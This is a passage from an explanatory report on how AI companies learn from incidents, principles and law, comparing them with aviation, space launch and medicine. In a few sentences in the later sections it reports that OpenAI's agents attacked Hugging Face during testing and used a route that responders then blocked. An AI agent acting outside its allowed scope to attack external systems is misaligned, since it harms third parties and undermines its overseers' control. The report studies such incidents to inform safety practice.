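| Equal opportunity: share of qualified applicants selected | 50 of 50 (100%) | 25 of 25 (100%) | No gap |
| Disparate impact: share of all applicants selected | 50 of 100 (50%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | Women's rate is half of men's |

A team that wants to launch can report the first row and leave out the second. They can't learn which measure to use from the principle "be fair" or from a news story about a biased hiring tool. They need someone who understands the measures and can ask, for example, whether the employer's definition of "qualified" is biased.

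### Launch dates and missing authority

Practitioners complain more consistently about the low priority of responsible AI work than about bad guidance. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies put other AI development first. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) examines how this happens. It draws on 25 interviews, 21 of them with people focused on responsible AI, and about 40 hours of observation at talks, conferences and webinars.

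The ethics staff generally found product teams friendly. One recalled that everyone said they wanted to help. But without support from senior leaders, the ethics staff lacked the authority and resources to get their recommendations carried out. They described three main obstacles:

- Companies organised their work around product launches, so teams tended to ignore any recommendation that might delay one.
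- Companies rewarded staff for measurable results, but a harm that never happens is hard to count.
- Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships and knowledge that ethics staff relied on.

These obstacles can keep a team from acting on a lesson from an incident as easily as on a principle. An engineer who learns that a competitor's chatbot gave dangerous medical advice may propose a two-week test. If the launch is a week away and the engineer's bonus depends on it, the test may still not happen. If the company then reorganises the team, the next group may not know that anyone proposed the test.

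Ali and colleagues also found that people who raised ethical problems took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. They cite a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80% said that at least one of their recommendations had not been implemented. The figure does not show what share of all recommendations companies failed to implement.

Wang and colleagues' participants described similar pressures. Ten of the 16 said responsible AI came second to a product's usefulness or the company's finances. One said their team tried to be "a steering wheel" rather than a gate, because a team that asked for too much would be ignored. This approach may get more advice accepted, but it gives up the power to stop a release. That power was also missing from OpenAI's agent tests. At a workshop on Rakova and colleagues' early findings, participants recommended giving people at several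 levels of a company a veto.

Some practitioners had found partial solutions. One persuaded teams to delay a release for a fixed number of weeks and show that they were working on the problem during that time. Teams accepted this because they knew when the delay would end. But the rule measures effort, so a team could work hard for three weeks and still release a biased model.

Another practitioner offered less compliance paperwork to teams that could show they were already dealing with responsible AI concerns. Others waited for a change that was happening anyway, such as a move to new hardware, and made their own changes at the same time.

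Following the common advice to start early can also take a lot of specialists' time. A participant at a financial company said that thousands of teams there were working on models at any time, and that about 80% of the models never went into use. If specialists reviewed every model early, they would do five reviews for each one that went into use. A quick check at the start and a full review later would take less time, but the full review would come when the team was impatient to launch.

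Budgets also change with the economy. Three participants said a recent downturn had led to hiring freezes and heavier workloads, and five said they had more resources for this work when business was good. Deng and colleagues report that start-ups generally find it harder than large companies to support responsible AI. A team may therefore stop testing for fairness because its company is short of money, even if its principles and knowledge of past failures have not changed.

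### How the law helps and gets in the way

Legal compliance is one of the few reasons for responsible AI work that many companies already budget for. Nearly all of Wang and colleagues' participants mentioned it, and one pointed out that fines could reach billions of dollars. In the wider literature, practitioners often present responsible AI as a requirement for doing business in regulated markets, because managers find that harder to postpone than an ethical request.

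A law can change practice before it takes effect. Deng and colleagues found many papers in which companies wrote policies, assigned resources or created new roles because they expected regulation. A participant in Wang and colleagues' study who worked in finance said their company already followed stricter rules than the law required, in case the law changed. Another was more cautious because a voluntary measure could conflict with a later rule.

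Legal risk also makes incidents more threatening to a company. One participant said that press coverage makes lawsuits more likely, and that even a weak case could force a company to hand over embarrassing documents. Managers who respond to a scandal may therefore be responding partly to legal risk. This makes it hard to credit the incident alone for a change, even if staff remember it as the reason.

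But five participants described regulation, or uncertainty about it, as an obstacle. For example, a rule against collecting data on gender can stop a company from checking whether its model treats men and women differently. One practitioner's company used people's pronouns instead. That may allow some testing, but it would misclassify some people and leave out anyone whose pronouns the company does not know.

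Companies may also do only what satisfies a regulator. In a few studies of finance, healthcare and human resources, organisations formally required fairness testing but rarely provided systematic support or staff with the right expertise. Deng and colleagues warn that committees and documents can satisfy legal requirements without changing a product. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) similarly argues that AI ethics in industry now has limited ability to address anything beyond compliance and product quality, but suggests that future regulation could help.

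These accounts suggest that a legal duty gets a company's attention more reliably than a voluntary principle. Whether the duty improves the product depends on what the law requires. A company that has to file a report may do nothing more than file it. If it had to explain what it did about each problem, its staff would at least have a reason to ask for time to fix the problems.

### The people researchers did not reach

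Interview studies depend on who is willing and able to talk. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements, advice from company lawyers or concerns about privacy. Four participants refused to be recorded. Employees are probably least free to discuss the most serious disputes, so the published accounts may leave out the worst failures and some of the most important interventions.

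Volunteers also tend to care about the subject already. Wang and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts and social media, and two of the three researchers worked for a responsible AI company. People whose job is to promote ethics know a lot about the obstacles, but they may see reasonable business decisions as neglect. They may also overestimate their own influence. An engineer who says that an incident led to a new test may be right, but researchers rarely check the test's history or ask the manager who approved it.

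The samples are mostly Western as well. Only nine of the 161 papers included participants from Asia. The review gives inconsistent figures for how many included people from the United States, about 80% in one place and 38% in another. This matters because laws and attitudes differ between places. One comparison found that American practitioners worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners were more optimistic that it could reduce income gaps between regions.

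Most of the reviewed papers concern older predictive systems, such as those that score loan applications, rather than generative AI. Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where the pace and stakes may create different problems. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) includes interviews with seven current and four former research scientists at companies building the most advanced models. The interviews covered deployment decisions but focused mainly on whether AI will automate AI research. They were not designed to find out whether engineers at those companies change their tests because of incidents or principles.

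## What aviation, space launch and medicine show about failures and rules

Interviews show what people in AI companies believe changed their work. Aviation, space launch and medicine have longer records, so researchers can check whether failures became rarer. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) reports that American Airlines had 24.8 accidents per million departures in 1957–1960 and 3.8 in 1981–1986. Aircraft, training and regulation also improved over those years, so the decline alone does not show how much the airline learned from its accidents.

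### Why space agencies learned more from failed launches

In 2002, the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of insulating foam during launch. According to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), the foam damaged a booster but did not impede the mission, and there was little follow-up. In 2003, the same kind of accident destroyed Columbia and killed its crew of seven. This time, investigators reviewed 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

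Madsen and Desai argue that NASA responded differently because it counted the Atlantis flight as a success. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), they tested whether organisations generally learn more from failures than from successes. They used data on more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 (about 9%) failed. *Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, summarises the data.

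Their model estimates the chance that an organisation's next launch will fail from its numbers of past successes and failures, giving older launches less weight. Organisations with past failures were less likely to fail again, while past successes made little difference. The model estimates that after a year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from a failure but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. At those rates, 56% of what they had learned from a failure would remain after five years (0.89⁵), but less than 1% of what they had learned from a success.

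These percentages measure how well past launches predict new ones, not how much engineers remember. Organisations that kept failing may also have stopped launching rockets, leaving mostly those that had improved.

### How random data can look like learning

A more serious problem is that this kind of model can find learning in data that contain none. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* demonstrates this with sets of 1,000 random attempts, each with the same 1% chance of failure. When the researchers ran the standard analysis on these sets, it indicated that past failures made later failures less likely, and the result was statistically significant about half the time instead of the expected 5%.

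A small example shows why. Suppose a rocket always has the same risk of failure and happens to fail on its 20th launch.

| Launch | Earlier successes | Earlier failures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18 | 0 | Success |
| 20 | 19 | 0 | Failure |
| 21 | 19 | 1 | Success |

The first 19 launches succeeded and launch 20 failed, so the model links more earlier successes with a higher risk. Launch 21 came after the same 19 successes plus one failure, and it succeeded. To fit both results, the model has to link the earlier failure with a lower risk, even though the rocket was equally dangerous on every launch.

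The researchers then analysed liver transplants in the United States. In the standard model, centres appeared to learn from patients' deaths, but the same model produced an effect about twice as large from random data. For a better test, the researchers used about 111,600 transplants to check whether one patient's death within a day affected the next patient at the same centre. After such a death, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was about 0.7 percentage points higher than the usual risk of just over 1%.

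This test would miss slow improvements, because a centre can hardly investigate a death and change its procedures before the next operation. Deaths could also cluster for other reasons, such as a shortage of experienced staff. Still, the simulations make Madsen and Desai's results much less convincing, including the 89% and 34% figures, which come from a similar model. The simulations do not prove that launch organisations failed to learn, because differences between the models might reduce the problem.

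### Airlines learned more from varied accidents

Haunschild and Sullivan studied 310 US airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents between 1983 and 1997. Two people read the official report on each one and sorted its causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error or a maintenance mistake. Haunschild and Sullivan then measured how varied the causes were:

variety = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

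Here, pᵢ is the share of an accident's causes in category i. An accident with a single cause scores zero, one with two mechanical faults and one pilot error scores 0.64, and one with a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance mistake scores 1.10.

Their model compares an airline's rate of accidents and incidents with the variety of their causes over the previous three years, giving recent years more weight. It also accounts for the airline's size, age and profits, and the number and severity of its past events. The average rate was about 4.1 events per 100,000 departures. Having more variety by one standard deviation, a typical difference between airlines, was associated with 1.66 fewer events per 100,000 departures when they measured variety across all of an airline's events, and 0.88 fewer when they measured it within each event.

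An airline had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without removing ice from the plane. In the other, maintenance workers forgot to replace covers on the engines, which then lost oil. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline noticed that both the pilot and the maintenance workers had been hurrying because the company put so much emphasis on punctuality. After either accident alone, managers could have blamed individual carelessness.

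The variety result is less vulnerable to the statistical problem than the launch result, because it uses a three-year window and concerns the kinds of causes, not only their number. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* still includes the study among those with similar models. The benefit also went mainly to airlines with few types of aircraft, and the largest carriers showed no benefit.

Haunschild and Sullivan also found that airlines that had made more errors of one type generally did not make fewer errors of that type later, except in accidents with only one cause. This suggests that AI teams reviewing their incidents should look for what different failures have in common, as well as write a test for each one.

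### Whether firms learn from other firms' failures

The people who built AI incident databases hoped that companies would learn from each other. Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet (2018), in *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, reviewed research on whether organisations do this, and several studies suggest that they can:

- Railway companies with more accidents than their peers learned more from the peers' accidents than from their own.
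- Heart surgeons improved after colleagues' failed operations, but their own successes helped them more than their own failures did. Dahlin and colleagues suggest that surgeons blamed bad luck for their own failures and their colleagues' decisions for the others.
- Banks learned more from other banks that had nearly failed than from those that had collapsed, perhaps because a bank that recovers can also show what saved it.

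The surgeons' results resemble those from the quizzes in which people learned better from other people's wrong answers. But *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* also lists the railway and surgery studies among those that use similar models, so the evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests.

Haunschild and Sullivan found that airlines with varied fleets had fewer accidents as the total distance flown by the industry rose. Dahlin and colleagues also cite this study as showing that airlines learned from other airlines' accidents. But the study used total distance to measure the experience of the rest of the industry, and that total rises every year, along with improvements in technology and regulation. The result therefore doesn't show that airlines had studied anyone else's accidents.

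More reports are not always better. *All failures are not made equal* found that firms learned from both small and large failures, but learning from one kind did not help them prevent the other. Firms that saw many small failures among their peers also learned more slowly from small failures. These findings cast doubt on the idea that collecting near misses will prevent disasters. Reports of near-disasters may still be more useful than reports of minor faults, but someone has to separate the two.

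An airline may not act on a good lesson from another airline, even when both fly the same aircraft. British Airways recommended changes to the Concorde's water deflector in 1995. According to Haunschild and Sullivan, investigators of Air France's fatal Concorde crash in 2000 found that Air France had not made those changes. The example does not show that the changes would have prevented the crash.

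Outside pressure seems to help companies learn from failures. *No Firm Is an Island* studied large airlines around the world from 1981 to 2011 and found that how quickly they learned depended partly on how strongly and actively industry-level bodies monitored them. This is probably the most relevant result for AI, because it suggests that publishing incidents will do more if somebody also checks what companies do about them.

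### Safety gets less attention as a failure recedes

NASA lost Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler used the two disasters to develop a theory that organisations alternate between learning and forgetting. They tested it in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), using data on drug companies that introduced approved drugs in the United States from 1997 to 2004.

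Avnet's *Never Again…*, an article by one of the researchers, reports that 33% of the 146 companies had a serious drug error. After the error, those companies applied for fewer patents, did more drug testing and published more about the results. The researchers interpret this as a shift from innovation to safety. The error's effect on safety weakened over time, and the companies turned to other activities that led to later errors.

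In Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?*, Polidoro gives several reasons why organizations fail to learn. The press and public lose interest, and a company's early success in avoiding another failure makes people feel safer than they are. New products and cost cuts then start to seem more urgent. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) says that this cycle occurs across all industries, but a study of drug companies and one space agency can't establish that.

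Clinical trials and patents are also only indirect measures of safety. A company might run more trials to satisfy a regulator without making better drugs. But the pattern is a good reason not to judge an AI company by what it does in the first few months after an incident. OpenAI paused major training runs soon after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It matters more whether its rules for stopping a test will still work in 2029, when many of the staff who remember the attack may have left.

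### Why the surgical checklist worked in some places and not others

A written rule should help a team retain a lesson when its staff change, and the surgical safety checklist is one of the best-studied examples. The World Health Organization (WHO) launched a campaign for safer surgery in 2007 and turned basic safety standards into a list that the surgical team goes through together, confirming details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. According to *Acceptance of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist among surgical personnel in hospitals*, the first trial took place in eight hospitals in cities with very different economic circumstances.

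In that trial, published in 2009, deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%. But a 2014 study of 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, found no significant change in deaths or complications after they introduced the checklist.

Later studies also found improvements. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation and its impact* covers a 500-bed hospital in Chile, and the review *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a much larger study in Scotland.

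| Where | Deaths after the checklist | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals in eight cities | 1.5% → 0.8% | The same hospitals beforehand |
| 101 hospitals in Ontario | No significant change | The same hospitals beforehand |
| One hospital in Chile | Almost 30% lower odds | The same hospital beforehand |
| All acute hospitals in Scotland | 36.6% relative reduction | Earlier years, and patients who did not have surgery |

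One possible explanation is that Ontario's hospitals were already doing most of what the checklist requires. The usual death rate for surgery in developed countries is about 0.4–0.8%, so the eight hospitals in the first trial ended up at the top of that range. The Chilean researchers suggest that the checklist may help mainly where standards are not yet high. This is plausible, but it means the checklist fixes particular lapses rather than halving the risk everywhere. A halving of deaths across Ontario's 101 hospitals would have been easy to detect.

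Another explanation is that hospitals said they were using the checklist but were not using it properly. Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014), in *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, interviewed 29 nurses, 13 surgeons and 9 anaesthetists and found that teams went through the checklist inconsistently and often recorded it as complete when it was not. Some AI practitioners feared the same thing when they helped design a fairness checklist.

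The way hospitals introduce a checklist may therefore matter as much as its contents. A later programme in South Carolina asked each hospital to set up a team of clinicians and executives and follow a twelve-part plan, according to *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*. Its designers had concluded from uneven results elsewhere that giving surgical teams a form was not enough and that the teams needed to change their behaviour.

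The first trial may also have overstated the benefit. Staff at hospitals in a trial know that researchers are watching, and comparing the same hospitals before and after can't separate the checklist's effect from that of other improvements made at the time. The Scottish study partly addresses this, because deaths did not follow the same pattern among patients who had no surgery. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, so other parts of the programme may explain some of the benefit.

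The checklist probably saves lives when it makes teams do something they would otherwise have skipped. An AI company could test this by counting how often a release checklist changes the product or delays a launch.

### Showing clinicians how they are doing

Audit and feedback is another way to make a guideline harder to ignore. Someone measures how often clinicians follow recommended practice, then shows them the results, often next to their colleagues' results or a target. For example, a clinic might tell its doctors that they prescribed antibiotics for 40% of colds, when the guideline supported very few of those prescriptions.

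The evidence is unusually good because researchers have randomly assigned many clinicians to receive feedback or not. *Reconsidering performance management to support innovative changes in health care services* describes an earlier systematic review of 140 trials, published by Cochrane. Feedback improved clinicians' practice overall, although the effect varied, and there were almost no reports of harmful side effects.

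A newer review, *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care*, looked at whether feedback reduces care that does patients little good. Across six trials, feedback lowered the odds of such care by 18%, but the evidence was of low certainty and compatible with anything from a 33% reduction to no effect. If 20% of patients would otherwise have received the unnecessary treatment, an 18% reduction in the odds would lower that share to about 17%. In a new setting, the effect could range from a large improvement to a moderate worsening.

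These gains are much smaller than the improvements in face recognition after the *Gender Shades* audit. One reason may be that an engineer can improve a program for every customer by retraining it, while a health system has to change the habits of thousands of doctors. The face recognition audits also named companies publicly and covered only five, whereas the medical reviews average over many trials. The medical evidence supports giving AI teams regular measurements of their own products, but it does not suggest that every team will respond strongly.

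### How aviation and hospitals learn from reports

In the United States, NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, where pilots, mechanics and others describe errors and near misses. Its analysts remove identifying details before adding reports to a public database. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation, although this does not cover crimes or accidents. People therefore have a reason to report a mistake that nobody else has noticed.

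The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents independently of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It publishes what happened and why, and recommends changes that the FAA can make mandatory. Haunschild and Sullivan could study the causes of accidents at 310 airlines because the NTSB had investigated the accidents and published its findings.

Airlines also share routine flight data. Flight Safety Foundation's *The Need for Learning From All Operations* (2022) describes programmes in the United States and Europe, and one run by the airlines' trade association, that combine data from many operators. An airline can compare itself with others that fly the same type of aircraft and look for trends without waiting for an accident.

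Hospitals have had much less success. Dahlin and colleagues report that the risk of train accidents fell by 70% over about 25 years and the risk of dying in a car accident by half, while estimates of the risk of dying from a hospital error rose by 350%. Part of that increase comes from new definitions and better measurement. Even allowing for this, they conclude that hospitals have improved little or not at all.

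One reason is that hospital staff often do not report errors, because they do not trust managers to look beyond the person who made the mistake. Orderlies and nurses are also less willing to discuss errors with doctors when the distance between the professions is large. This fear of blame is reasonable. In a re-examination of industrial accidents described by Dahlin and colleagues, operators had caused 30–40% of the accidents, although the original investigations had blamed them for 70–80%.

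Hospital failures are also harder to interpret than plane crashes, because a patient can die after the right treatment or recover after the wrong one. Planes rarely crash when everyone has done everything right, so a crash is a much clearer sign that something needs fixing. Many AI failures are as hard to interpret as those in hospitals, since a chatbot can give a bad answer after a sensible change to its training and still give mostly good answers after a careless one.

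Finally, staff may fix a problem only for the patient in front of them. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* quotes a study by Tucker and Edmondson, who found that failures were a regular part of nurses' work but that hospitals were not learning from them. A nurse who borrows a missing drug from another ward helps the patient, but the drug may be missing again the next day. OpenAI's responders did something similar when they blocked the route its agents had used and resumed testing.

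### Which of aviation's advantages AI has

Aviation's record suggests that people learn most from failures when independent investigators examine them, staff can report them safely, other companies use the same equipment, and someone can require a fix. Knowing the number of flights also helps, because researchers can then calculate failure rates. In late 2026, AI development meets some of these conditions, but none fully.

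| Condition | In aviation | In AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Independent investigators | The NTSB investigates accidents and publishes the causes | Mostly missing: regulators have investigated a few cases, such as a fatal self-driving crash, but METR needed OpenAI's invitation |
| Protected reporting | NASA removes names, and the FAA usually waives penalties | Partial: California keeps reports from the public, but other developers cannot read them either |
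| Shared equipment | Many airlines fly the same aircraft | Partial: many products use the same base model, but leading developers build their own |
| Power to require a fix | The FAA can order changes or ground aircraft | Partial: Italy's data protection authority forced changes to ChatGPT, but the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems |
| Known amount of use | Airlines record departures and distance flown | Partial: companies know how much people use their products, but few publish enough to calculate failure rates |

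No study has separated the effects of these conditions. Aviation developed all of them, so its good record can't show which ones are essential. The worldwide airline study supports the view that monitoring is important, and the hospital evidence suggests that reporting does little when staff fear blame. The case for shared equipment is weaker, as the Concorde example shows.

Shared equipment also helps with only some AI failures. If a base model reveals private data, its developer can fix the problem for many customers at once. But if a bank misuses the model to judge loan applications, it might learn more from another company's hiring tool than from an unrelated product built on the same model.

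Separating learning from punishment may be the hardest condition to copy. Pilots can report to NASA knowing that the FAA will usually not use their reports to penalize them. An AI company that reports an incident to California's emergency office has less protection, because officials may pass the report to other state agencies.
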